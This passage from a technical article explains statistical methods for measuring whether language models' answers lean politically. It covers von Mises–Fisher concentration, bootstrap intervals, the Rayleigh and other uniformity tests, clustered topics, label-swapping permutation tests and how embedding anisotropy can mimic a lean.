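The other is repetition. Asking about 20 topics 50 times each gives 1,000 answers, and 1/√1,000 is 0.03. But the repeats are not independent, and if a model repeats its answer on each topic exactly, the floor is 1/√20, or 0.22. Each topic's repeated answers should first be reduced to one direction, and the n in these formulas should be the number of topics.

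### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

R̄ describes a set of answers without saying what shape the set has. The von Mises–Fisher distribution adds a bell shape around one direction. Its density at a unit vector x is

f(x) = C · exp(κ μ · x)

where μ is the mean direction and C is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The density depends only on the angle between x and μ. The concentration κ sets how quickly it falls off as the angle grows: at κ = 0 all directions are equally likely, and as κ grows the vectors crowd around μ.

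The best-fitting μ is simply the mean direction of the sample. The best-fitting κ is the value that makes the distribution's own resultant length equal to R̄. That equation involves a ratio of Bessel functions and has no simple solution, as Sra (2016) explains in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning*. The usual approximation for vectors with p coordinates is

κ ≈ R̄(p − R̄²) / (1 − R̄²)

For the five answers, the approximation gives 0.48 × (2 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23) ≈ 1.1. One or two steps of Newton's method improve the result, but the approximation is already accurate and avoids Bessel functions, which can overflow a computer's number range in high dimensions.

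κ values from spaces of different dimension are not comparable because the formula for κ depends on the dimension p. When R̄ is small, κ is roughly p times R̄, so the same R̄ gives a far larger κ in a high-dimensional embedding than on a circle.

| Number of coordinates | κ when R̄ = 0.4 | R̄ when κ = 100 | κ from 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 30 | 0.73 | 6 |
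| 1,536 | 731 | 0.065 | 155 |

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports a κ of around 100 for satellite-image embeddings of the same type of land. In 64 dimensions, that is a tight cluster. But in the 1,536 dimensions of a common text embedding, 100 random directions typically produce a higher κ, about 155, so a reader who doesn't know the dimension could mistake noise for strong agreement.

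A high-dimensional sphere has many more directions at right angles to μ than close to it, so a larger κ is needed to outweigh them and keep the average cosine at 0.4.

Estimates of κ also tend to be too high in small samples, for the same reason that R̄ does. Jabbar and colleagues simulated points on a circle with a true κ of 1 and found that the standard estimate of κ² was on average 40% too high with 20 points and 8% too high with 100. They also proved that no unbiased estimator of κ exists for any sample size. If an estimator's average value depends only on κ, that average must be a smooth function of κ². An unbiased estimator's average would be κ itself, which is not a smooth function of κ² because the square root has an infinitely steep slope at 0.

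They propose estimating κ² through a series instead, which cut the error to about 1% for 20 points. Their results for word embeddings are less convincing. Across 20 clusters of words, the standard estimate exceeded theirs by up to 24%, and they consider theirs more accurate. But each cluster contained at least 446 words, far too many for sampling bias to explain a gap that large. The gap is almost exactly what one would expect from stopping their series after three terms, as they did for this test.

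The distribution also has only one peak and spreads equally on every side of it. A model that leans left on the economy and right on crime would have two clusters of answers, and the fitted μ could fall between them, where there are no answers. Whether a single peak is realistic depends on the data. *Steer-to-Detect* found one peak in the activations for human text and another in those for machine text, with similar concentrations. Text embeddings of answers can form many more clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors from 15 models on each of 12 topics, including time and love. Mixtures of von Mises–Fisher distributions fitted best with 22 to 41 clusters per topic. For a study of lean, R̄ or c̄ is usually the better number to report, since each keeps the same meaning whatever the distribution's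 shape or dimension.

### Intervals from resampled topics

A different list of topics would have given a somewhat different R̄ and mean direction. The bootstrap estimates how different, by treating the topics in the study as a stand-in for the whole topic space:

1. Draw n topics at random from the n in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of a topic's answers together whenever it comes up.
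3. Compute R̄ and the mean direction for this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times and measure how much the results vary.

For the 70–30 split over 100 topics, the middle 95% of results runs from about 0.22 to 0.58, which corresponds to a left-wing share of 61% to 79%. For the mean direction, Beran builds a cone around the estimate, or an arc on a plane, wide enough to contain 95% of the resampled directions.

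Step 2 matters because answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models handle long-term memories, resamples whole prompts for this reason. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares language models' research proposals, resampling whole groups of related proposals gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling the comparisons one by one, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes resampling the topics and then the answers within each topic. This usually widens the interval a little more.

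The bootstrap assumes that the topics are a random sample from the topic space, but most questionnaires use topics that someone chose. An interval of 0.22 to 0.58 therefore does not account for the possibility that the chosen topics favour one side overall.

The bootstrap interval for R̄ is unreliable when R̄ is close to zero. Each resample adds sampling noise, which makes the resampled values of R̄ too high on average. Since R̄ also cannot be negative, the middle 95% of these values will almost never include 0. An interval that excludes 0 is therefore no evidence of a lean. Detecting a lean requires a significance test, which compares R̄ with the values expected if the answers had no preferred direction.

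### Why the mean direction can be unstable

If the answers have no common direction, every unit vector fits them equally well, and Beran notes that the mean direction is then undefined. But the unit vectors in a finite sample almost never cancel exactly, so software will nearly always return an angle.

That angle can mean little, as the five answers show. If one of the two answers at 180° had been at 0° instead, the sum would be (0.29, −1.71) and the mean direction 280°. That single change would move the model from left-libertarian to libertarian and slightly right of centre.

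Collecting more answers reduces the chance error in the mean direction but does not eliminate it. For 100 widely scattered answers on a circle, chance typically moves the average vector sideways by about 0.07. This turns the mean direction by about 10° if R̄ is 0.4 and by about 35° if R̄ is 0.1.

The mean direction is harder to estimate for embeddings, because almost all the noise in a high-dimensional space is at right angles to the true direction. If 100 answers come from a population with a true resultant length of 0.1 and their noise is spread over many dimensions, the noise in their mean is as long as the signal, and the estimated direction is typically 45° from the true one. A study that reports a mean direction should also report its confidence cone, and should not report a direction if the cone covers most of the circle.

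### What R̄ has measured in language models

Researchers have applied these quantities to language models mainly to measure consistency across answers to the same question or within a text. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether scattered answers are more often wrong, using Directional Concentration Uncertainty, which scores ten repeated answers by 1/κ. They asked three older open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, 300 questions from each of three text datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open). They also tested two models that can read images on 150 science questions with pictures.

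The paper measures success by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Guessing scores 0.5. On the text questions, the new method scored between 0.56 and 0.75. Semantic entropy, the established alternative, which groups answers by meaning, scored between 0.58 and 0.82. It scored higher than the new method in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, though mostly by less than the margin of error, so the paper's claim that its method matches or exceeds semantic entropy is somewhat generous for text. On the picture questions, the new method scored higher for both models, 0.67 to 0.51 and 0.56 to 0.52. But there the same embedding model was used both to supply the vectors and to decide which answers counted as correct, which may have helped the new method.

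Ranking the questions by R̄, or by the average cosine between answers, would give the same AUROC as ranking them by the von Mises–Fisher κ. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the questions, and with ten answers per question and one embedding model, κ rises whenever R̄ does. *Distance Is All You Need* (2025) uses a similarly simple score, the total distance of the answers from their average, for the same purpose.

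A model can be perfectly consistent in this sense and still have no overall lean. If it gives the same firm answer every time it is asked about a topic, left-wing on half the topics and right-wing on the other half, its R̄ is 1 within each topic and 0 across them. Another model might answer inconsistently on every topic, taking the left-wing side 70% of the time. Its R̄ within each topic is only 0.4, yet its usual answer is left-wing on every topic.

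Even as a measure of consistency, R̄ needs a baseline when it is computed from embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72 between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. If ten answers had an average pairwise cosine of 0.7, their R̄ would be √(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.85 by the identity above. Ten answers with different ideas can therefore look nearly unanimous because they share a subject and a format.

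In *Contextualized Word Vector-based Methods for Discovering Semantic Differences*, Nagata, Takamura and colleagues (2023) used the length of the average vector to measure how varied a word's uses are. They ran essays by native and non-native writers of English through the language model BERT and took its vector for each occurrence of a word. They then compared the two groups using an approximate ratio of their κ values, which is legitimate because both values come from the same space, so the dimension cancels.

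"Course" had a longer average vector among the non-native writers, who used it in "of course" 87% of the time, compared with 63% for native writers. "Completely" also had a longer average vector among the non-native writers, but partly because 39 of their passages copied a sentence containing the word from the essay prompt. Repeated text could also inflate the vector's length in a study of lean if a model opens every answer with the same disclaimer or repeats the wording of the question.

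*Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* applied R̄ to the tokens (words and word fragments) within a single text. It used a language model to rewrite each of 1,000 film reviews twice, once with the most important phrase at the start and once with it at the end. Three open models then processed all the versions. At each layer, R̄ measured how closely the vectors for a review's tokens pointed the same way. It was higher in late layers than in early ones, and higher for the rewritten reviews than for the originals in nearly all layers.

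The study links the second result to the position of the key phrase. But both rewritten versions were also less natural to the models than the originals, and the study acknowledges that some of its measures may reflect the rewriting itself. Neither result concerns the opinion a review expresses.

The study's reason for including R̄ does apply to lean. Several of its other measures are computed from the singular values of the matrix of token vectors and do not distinguish a vector from its opposite. If "good" and "bad" had exactly opposite vectors, those measures would treat the two words as identical, whereas R̄ for the pair would be 0. Measuring lean requires this sensitivity to sign because left-wing and right-wing answers have to offset each other.

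## Testing whether directions are uniform

An R̄ above the noise floor can still arise by chance. The null hypothesis of a uniformity test is that the n answers are independent and that each is equally likely to point in any direction on the circle or sphere. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

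### The Rayleigh test

The most common uniformity test, which the physicist Lord Rayleigh introduced, depends only on R̄ and the sample size. For vectors with p coordinates, the statistic is

p · n · R̄²

Under the null hypothesis, each coordinate of the vectors' sum is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance n/p, because the squares of a unit vector's p coordinates add up to 1. Dividing each coordinate of the sum by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them gives p · n · R̄². This statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, whose mean is p. The statistic equals p when R̄ is at the noise floor of 1/√n.

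Suppose 100 answers on the Political Compass plane have an R̄ of 0.2. The statistic is 2 × 100 × 0.04 = 8. With two degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding a value x is exp(−x/2), so the p-value is exp(−4) ≈ 0.018. With 100 answers, any R̄ above 0.173 is significant at the 5% level. The five answers in the earlier example, with an R̄ of 0.48, have a statistic of 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.3, so they don't provide evidence of a lean.

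On a single left–right axis, the statistic is nR̄², and the test is the usual test of whether a coin is fair. If 100 answers split 70–30, the statistic is 16 and the p-value is about 0.00006.

Testing 20 models at the 0.05 level produces one false positive on average when none of them leans. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies Holm's correction to every comparison, including any the analyst might prefer to leave out. With 20 models, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to be significant, so 0.018 would not qualify.

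### Naming the direction in advance

Since most studies have found a left-libertarian lean, a researcher might want to test for that direction in particular. The V-test does this by using only the part of the average vector that points in the predicted direction. If δ is the angle between the predicted direction and the observed mean direction, the statistic is

√(pn) · R̄ · cos δ

which has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015), in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives*, proved that no test is better at detecting a weak concentration around a known direction in large samples.

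For the 100 answers with an R̄ of 0.2, a perfect prediction of the direction gives a test statistic of 2.83 and a p-value of 0.002. A prediction that is 45° off gives a statistic of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.023, slightly higher than the Rayleigh test's p-value. A prediction that is 60° off gives a p-value of 0.08.

Biologists use the V-test to check whether released pigeons fly towards home. Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2018), in *Circular data in biology*, simulated 10,000 samples for each of many set-ups and measured power, the share of samples in which a test correctly rejects uniformity. When samples were small, the V-test had about 5–10% more power than the Rayleigh test. A predicted direction 20° off reduced this advantage only slightly, but one 45° off removed it.

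A significant V-test does not show that the answers point in the predicted direction, because a model that leans purely libertarian (270°) could easily pass a V-test for left-libertarian (225°). Landler and colleagues therefore recommend always checking whether the confidence interval for the mean direction includes the predicted direction. The researcher also has to choose that direction before seeing the data. In the example, using the observed mean direction as the prediction lowers the p-value from 0.018 to 0.002.

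### Patterns with two or more peaks

The Rayleigh test cannot detect a pattern whose vectors cancel. If 50 answers point to 45° and 50 to 225°, R̄ is 0 and the p-value is 1, even though the answers are not uniform. Data like these, which gather at two opposite ends of a line, are called axial.

On a circle, the standard remedy for two opposite peaks is to double every angle, so that 45° becomes 90° and 225° becomes 450°, which is also 90°. The doubled angles all point the same way, so their R̄ is 1 and the Rayleigh test now detects the pattern easily. Tripling the angles does the same for three evenly spaced peaks. Researchers have to choose the multiplier in advance, and the method works best when the peaks are evenly spaced and equal in size.

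The Bingham test extends this idea to spheres. It uses the matrix S, the average of xxᵀ over all the answers, which does not change if a vector x is replaced by its opposite. Under uniformity, S should be close to 1/p on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The statistic is

(n p (p + 2) / 2) · (trace(S²) − 1/p)

with (p − 1)(p + 2)/2 degrees of freedom. On a circle, it equals the Rayleigh statistic for the doubled angles.

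*A general maximal projection approach to uniformity testing on the hypersphere* (Borodavka and Ebner, 2023) measured the power of these and other tests on 5,000 simulated samples per pattern, each containing 100 directions. The Kuiper test in the last column compares the cumulative share of angles around the circle with the share expected under uniformity.

| Pattern on the circle | Rayleigh | Rayleigh on doubled angles | Kuiper |
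|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| One peak (κ = 0.5) | 89% | 6% | 84% |
| Two opposite peaks, equal sizes (κ = 1) | 5% | 26% | 8% |
| The same two peaks, split 25–75 | 81% | 25% | 80% |
| Three evenly spaced peaks | 5% | 6% | 75% |
| Four evenly spaced peaks | 6% | 6% | 47% |

With two equal opposite peaks, the Rayleigh test rejects uniformity no more often than for random data. A 25–75 split restores most of its power because the peaks no longer cancel completely, but a smaller second peak can still hide part of a real lean. *Parallel alignment of radio AGN jets and large cosmic web structures* (2026) tests whether the jets of distant galaxies line up. It gives a smaller second peak as the likely reason its circular tests showed a weaker alignment than expected.

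Broader tests combine several multiples of the angles. If R̄ₖ is the resultant length after multiplying every angle by k, the statistic is a weighted sum of 2nR̄₁², 2nR̄₂², 2nR̄₃² and so on. Evarist Giné introduced this family, known as Sobolev tests, in 1975. The Rayleigh test uses only k = 1 and the Bingham test only k = 2. Any test with a finite number of terms misses some non-uniform patterns.

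The test usually named after Giné is based on the sine of the angle between each pair of vectors. Since the sine is 0 for both identical and opposite vectors, the test is good at detecting axial patterns but poor at detecting a single weak peak. On an ordinary sphere, Borodavka and Ebner found that it had 99% power against one axial pattern, compared with 6% for the Rayleigh test. Against a single peak, it had 5% power, compared with 67% for the Rayleigh test.

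The Hermans–Rasson test adds a term that does distinguish opposite vectors. If dᵢⱼ is the angle between answers i and j, from 0 to π, its statistic is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ (π/2 − dᵢⱼ) − 2.895 (sin dᵢⱼ − 2/π) ]

The first part is large when the answers are close together, and the second is large when they are close together or opposite. The p-value is (Q + 1)/10,000, where Q is the number of samples, out of 9,999 simulated uniform samples of the same size as the observed one, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed statistic.

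In *Circular data in biology*, Landler and colleagues recommended the Rayleigh test unless researchers suspected several peaks. A year later, in *The Hermans–Rasson test as a powerful alternative to the Rayleigh test*, Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2019) recommended the Hermans–Rasson test for routine use instead. They found that it had almost as much power as the Rayleigh test against one peak and far more against two opposite peaks. With three or four evenly spaced peaks, every test they tried was weak even with 60 observations, except that a test by Pycke could detect three very tight peaks.

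That advice suits a biologist who wants to know whether animals have any preferred directions. For a study of lean, the Rayleigh test is the better main test, because lean means a tendency towards one side. A significant Hermans–Rasson result could come from two opposite groups of answers with no lean overall. The broader tests are useful as a second step, to check whether a low R̄ hides some other pattern.

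Another option is to add the Rayleigh and Bingham statistics. Reverbel (2026), in *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere*, studied a test that uses the data to set the number of terms. He showed that when patterns are weak, the test almost always uses one term, which makes it a Rayleigh test with the same weakness. He solved this by requiring at least two terms. The extra term reduces power against a single peak. In the example with a Rayleigh statistic of 8, a Bingham statistic at its chance level of 2 would bring the total to 10 with four degrees of freedom, and the p-value would rise from 0.018 to 0.04.

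### Leans on a few topics and coarse answers

A model might lean strongly on a handful of topics and answer the rest at random. If 10 of 100 answers point in exactly the same direction and 90 are random, the Rayleigh statistic is typically about 3.8, with a p-value of 0.15. *Detecting Planted Structure in Circular Data* (Ameen and Hajek, 2026) shows that such groups become much harder to detect when they are smaller than about √n, where n is the number of answers, so the threshold for 100 answers is about 10. As n grows, a group below that size must be more and more tightly concentrated to be detected. The paper proposes sliding an arc of fixed width around the circle and recording the largest number of answers it contains at any position. The analyst must choose the width of the arc, and a group found this way is evidence of a lean on those topics only.

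Questionnaires also produce coarse angles, but most uniformity tests assume that no two angles are equal. In *Grouped circular data in biology*, Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2020) rounded uniform data to the nearest 10° and counted false positives, which should occur 5% of the time. The Rayleigh test's false-positive rate stayed at about 5%. The Hermans–Rasson and Kuiper tests had too many false positives in larger samples, and two tests based on the gaps between neighbouring angles had rates above 50% with only 50 observations. Adding a tiny random amount to every angle, in both the real and the simulated samples, fixed the problem.

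The Political Compass is coarser still, since a single answer can point in only four directions. Doubling the angles leaves two possible directions, which makes the chi-squared approximation inaccurate and raises the false positive rate to about 8%. A simpler method is to count the answers in each direction and apply an ordinary chi-squared test to the counts.

### High-dimensional embeddings

The noise floor for 100 answers is 0.10 in any number of dimensions, but R̄ varies much less around it when there are many. Cutting and colleagues use the fact that, for large p,

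(p · n · R̄² − p) / √(2p)

is approximately standard normal under uniformity, whatever the ratio of n to p. For 100 embeddings with 768 coordinates, the result is significant at the 0.05 level when p · n · R̄² exceeds 768 + 1.645 × √1,536 ≈ 832. That corresponds to an R̄ of about 0.104.

| Coordinates | Noise floor (n = 100) | Smallest significant R̄ | Corrected R̄ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
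| 2 | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| 768 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.029 |
| 1,536 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.024 |

The last column removes the part of R̄ that comes from sample size, as in the formula for c̄, the average cosine between distinct answers. With 100 answers in 768 dimensions, a common direction with a true resultant length of about 0.03 can be significant. Even such a tiny average cosine can be detected because the answers form 4,950 pairs and the cosine between two random vectors in that space is rarely far from 0. A p-value from embeddings therefore shows little about the size of a lean, and a study should report c̄ or the corrected R̄ beside it.

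Predicting the direction in advance also helps more in high dimensions. With 100 answers and 768 coordinates, the Rayleigh test has an 80% chance of detecting a common direction when the true resultant length is about 0.036. A test for a direction named in advance has the same chance when the length is about 0.009.

Cutting and colleagues proved that, when no direction is specified in advance, the Rayleigh test has the most power against weak von Mises–Fisher concentration in large samples, among tests that treat all directions alike. The Watson distribution is an axial counterpart with density proportional to exp(κ(μ · x)²), which is the same at x and −x, so the Rayleigh test cannot detect it however large κ is. The Bingham test is optimal against Watson patterns when the sample is much larger than the number of dimensions, but it is weak against von Mises–Fisher patterns.

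Jiang and Pham (2025), in *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres*, found a test that covers both. They proved that the uniform distribution is the only one that produces its particular distribution of cosines between pairs of independent vectors. Their test therefore works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of answers.
2. For each value t from −1 to 1, find the share of cosines at or below t.
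3. Find the largest gap between this share and the share expected under uniformity.
4. Multiply the gap by √(n(n − 1)/2) and reject uniformity if the result exceeds 1.36.

With 100 answers, a gap of about 0.019 is enough. In simulations with 80 vectors in 80 dimensions, the test had slightly less power than the Rayleigh test against von Mises–Fisher data. In a simulation with 400 vectors in 600 dimensions, it also detected Watson data, which the Rayleigh test failed to detect.

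The test's breadth is a drawback for measuring lean because it also rejects uniformity when the vectors occupy only some of the available dimensions. Text embeddings tend to do this whatever opinions the texts express.

### Topics that are not independent

All the p-values so far assume that each topic is separate evidence. But a model's answers on abortion, contraception and sex education are likely to be related, and ten questions about taxes may all measure one attitude.

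Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Leslie Kish defined. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites it to explain why repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. The same formula works for related topics. If the answers come in clusters of m and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the design effect is

1 + ρ(m − 1)

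The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. For 100 answers in ten clusters of ten with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the answers carry about as much information as 100/5.5 ≈ 18 independent ones. The Rayleigh statistic in the example falls from 8 to 8/5.5 ≈ 1.45, and the p-value rises from 0.018 to 0.48. The observed R̄ of 0.2 is now below the noise floor, the value chance typically produces, which is 0.23.

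For directions, the correlation within clusters can be estimated from cosines. A real lean also makes answers in the same cluster more alike, so the correction should depend on how much higher the average cosine is within clusters than between them. A model with a strong lean and unrelated topics would have the same average cosine within and between clusters, and would need no correction.

The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed standard errors that adjust for clusters of related questions. A cluster of perfectly correlated answers counts as a single observation, while uncorrelated answers leave the standard error unchanged. One analysis in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideology in language models, used only 116 survey questions, each answered for up to 2,700 fictional biographies. With standard errors adjusted for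 repeated questions and biographies, the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

A questionnaire with ten policy areas is a small study even if it contains hundreds of questions, because ten clusters are too few for this adjustment to be reliable. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and notes that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level can have false positive rates of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that intervals based on clustered standard errors can also fail in small evaluations.

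### Why an impartial model need not be uniform

Uniformity is a stricter condition than having no lean. Suppose a questionnaire has 70 economic topics and 30 social ones, and a model picks a side on each by coin toss. On average, 35 answers point left, 35 right, 15 up and 15 down. The model has no lean, but its answers are not uniform because most of the topics are economic. After doubling the angles, 70 answers point to 0° and 30 to 180°, so R̄ is 0.4 and the p-value is about 0.0000001. The Bingham test would reject uniformity because of the questionnaire's mix of topics.

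The Rayleigh test is less sensitive to this problem, with a false positive rate of about 6% instead of 5%. But its results are badly misleading if something other than opinion, such as a shared format or the geometry of the embedding, gives all the answers a common direction.

One alternative is to compare the answers with random vectors that share some of their structure. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* treats a departure from uniformity as weak evidence, and instead compares the real vectors with random ones that have the same average and covariance. This works for studying features such as clustering and curvature, but it would not work for lean, because random vectors with the same average as the answers would also have almost the same R̄. Setting the random vectors' average to 0 would avoid this problem, but 100 answers are too few to estimate the covariance of 768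 coordinates reliably.

### Swapping the labels of matched pairs

A randomisation test can avoid the assumption of uniformity altogether. It uses the matched texts for and against each proposal, with one side labelled left and the other right, and counts an answer's score as positive if the answer is closer to the left-wing text. Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of the score and changes nothing else. If the model has no lean, the labels should not matter, and either sign should be equally likely. The test has four steps:

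1. Average the scores over all topics.
2. Toss a coin for each topic, and swap its labels if the coin lands heads.
3. Average the new scores, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 random averages.
4. Count the number Q that are at least as far from 0 as the original average. The p-value is (Q + 1)/10,000.

With few topics, the test can check every combination of swaps. Suppose eight topics have scores of 0.3, 0.5, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.25 to the left. Of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations, eight give an average of 0.25 or more and eight give −0.25 or less. The p-value is therefore 16/256 ≈ 0.06, which is not enough to show a lean even though six of the eight answers lean left.

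The method also works with unit vectors, using R̄ instead of the average score. Each vector points from the midpoint of a matched pair of texts towards the answer, along the line between the two texts, and a swap reverses it. The swaps keep economic topics on the economic axis and social topics on the social axis, so an uneven mix of topics cannot produce a false lean. The average R̄² over all possible swaps is exactly 1/n, even if most vectors lie along the same line.

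The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that without a lean, swapping the labels would leave the probabilities of all the results unchanged. The assumption fails if the left-wing and right-wing texts differ in some other systematic way. For example, if the left-wing texts are usually longer and the model's long answers resemble long texts, the test will find a lean that is due to length. This is another reason to match the texts for length and tone.

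*Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) deals with the same assumption in a related test. The test compares how varied two words' uses are by shuffling embeddings between them and recomputing R̄. But two words normally have different mean directions, so a plain shuffle would confound that difference with a difference in variety. The method therefore reflects one set of vectors before shuffling so that the mean directions match, which leaves the angles within each set unchanged. A study of lean should not copy this step, because its purpose is to measure the mean direction.

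The coin tosses also have to be independent. If topics come in clusters, the analyst should swap all the labels in a cluster together. Ten clusters then give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024 ≈ 0.002. With five clusters, the minimum is 2/32 ≈ 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level. The analyst also has to decide which side of each topic is left-wing before seeing the answers, since relabelling a few topics afterwards can create or remove a lean.

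The test treats an even split between left and right as the neutral result. Suppose the evidence supports the left-wing answer on 65 of 100 topics and the right-wing answer on 35. A model that always follows the evidence would have an R̄ of 0.3 and a p-value of about 0.003.

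## The shared direction of text embeddings

Most embedding models map even unrelated texts to vectors that point partly the same way. A uniformity test on raw text embeddings will therefore almost always find a common direction, whatever opinions the texts express. This shared direction is a form of anisotropy, the uneven use of a vector space, and is easy to mistake for a lean.

### How anisotropy imitates a lean

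Let x and y be the unit vectors of two texts picked independently from a large collection, and let M be the average vector of the whole collection. Because the picks are independent, the expected cosine between the two is

E[x · y] = E[x] · E[y] = M · M = ‖M‖²

The average cosine between unrelated texts is the square of the collection's resultant length, R̄. If the average cosine is 0.49, R̄ is 0.7, even if the texts are recipes and football reports. On a single left–right axis, an R̄ of 0.7 would mean that 85% of the answers fell on one side.

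Now suppose two models lean opposite ways by 0.1, on top of a shared component of 0.7 at right angles to the lean.

| Model | Shared direction | Left–right direction | Resultant length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| No lean | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Leans right | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.71 |

The mean directions of the two leaning models have a cosine of (0.49 − 0.01)/0.50 = 0.96, so the models appear to lean almost the same way. A lean changes the resultant length by less than 0.01. The Rayleigh test doesn't distinguish the models either, since all three have resultant lengths far above its threshold of about 0.104 for 100 embeddings with 768 coordinates. Subtracting the shared 0.7 from the two leaning models' mean vectors leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which point in opposite directions.

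### From word vectors to text embeddings

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between activations for randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and that a cosine means little without a baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average.

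Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to a handful of coordinates by measuring how much each one contributed to the average cosine. In two late layers of the model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of it. In the last layer, that coordinate's average value was 180, against about −0.08 for the others. These "rogue dimensions" tended to vary with punctuation and a word's position in the text, and they were not the coordinates that most affected the models' predictions. Standardising every coordinate (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity.

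Those studies are dated, and they concern activations for single words. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2026) provides current measurements for models built to embed whole texts. Ren and colleagues embedded 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia with each of 38 models and averaged the resulting unit vectors, so the length of each average is an R̄. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.86 and was above 0.5 for 34 of the models. That count overstates how common the problem is, because they deliberately added models with long averages. Still, the 0.7 in the example above is realistic, since one of IBM's Granite models has an average of length 0.71.

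### The dispute over average cosine

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argued that average cosine does not measure anisotropy. They define vectors as isotropic if their variance is the same in every direction, wherever their mean lies. In a round cloud far from the origin, all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so the average cosine is close to 1 even though the cloud is isotropic. Moving the cloud's centre to the origin lowers the average cosine to 0. A long, thin cloud centred on the origin also has an average cosine of 0, though nearly all its variance lies along one line.

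Their alternative, IsoScore, ignores the average and uses only the variances. It is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when one direction has all of it. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, trained language models to be either more or less isotropic in this sense and found that less isotropy improved performance on most tasks, so unequal variance is not necessarily a fault.

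*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measures both properties in 19 models. The resultant lengths below are the square roots of the average cosines.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Resultant length | IsoScore | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 41% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.83 | 0.118 | 0.2% |
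| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.76 | 0.002 | 15% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.56 | 0.152 | 0.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.370 | 0.4% |

E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B but spreads its variance far more evenly, so average cosine and evenness of variance measure different things. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both for that reason. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) keeps the older usage of "anisotropy", measuring it by average cosine and by a ratio that equals R̄ when all the vectors have length 1.

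Rudman and colleagues are right about the definition, but the distance of the average from the origin still inflates R̄. Average cosine is therefore the right warning sign for a study of lean.

Unequal variance is a separate problem for the significance test. The threshold of 0.104 assumes that the vectors vary equally in all 768 directions, but Parupudi estimates that GPT-2's embeddings effectively use about two. In two dimensions, 100 random directions have an R̄ above 0.104 about a third of the time. The usual test could therefore produce many false positives even after the shared direction is removed.

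### Removing the shared direction

The simplest remedy is to subtract a baseline mean μ, the average embedding of a reference collection of texts, from each answer's embedding e. In the example, this leaves only the lean.

Ethayarajh used a shortcut, subtracting the average cosine of random pairs from the measured one. In the example this gives 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 lean, as it should be. But the shortcut works only if the lean is at right angles to the shared direction. A lean of 0.1 with or against the shared direction would make the average cosine 0.8² = 0.64 or 0.6² = 0.36, and the shortcut would give +0.15 or −0.13. Subtracting the vectors instead of the cosines avoids this error.

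A second remedy is to project out the mean direction. If μ̂ is μ scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

e − (e · μ̂) μ̂

Projection removes a text's entire component along μ̂, so the analyst doesn't need to have the length of μ right. Suppose the answers have a shared component of 0.8, while the baseline texts have only 0.7. Subtraction leaves 0.1 of the shared component, which is as large as the lean itself, while projection leaves none. But projection also removes any part of the lean that lies along μ̂.

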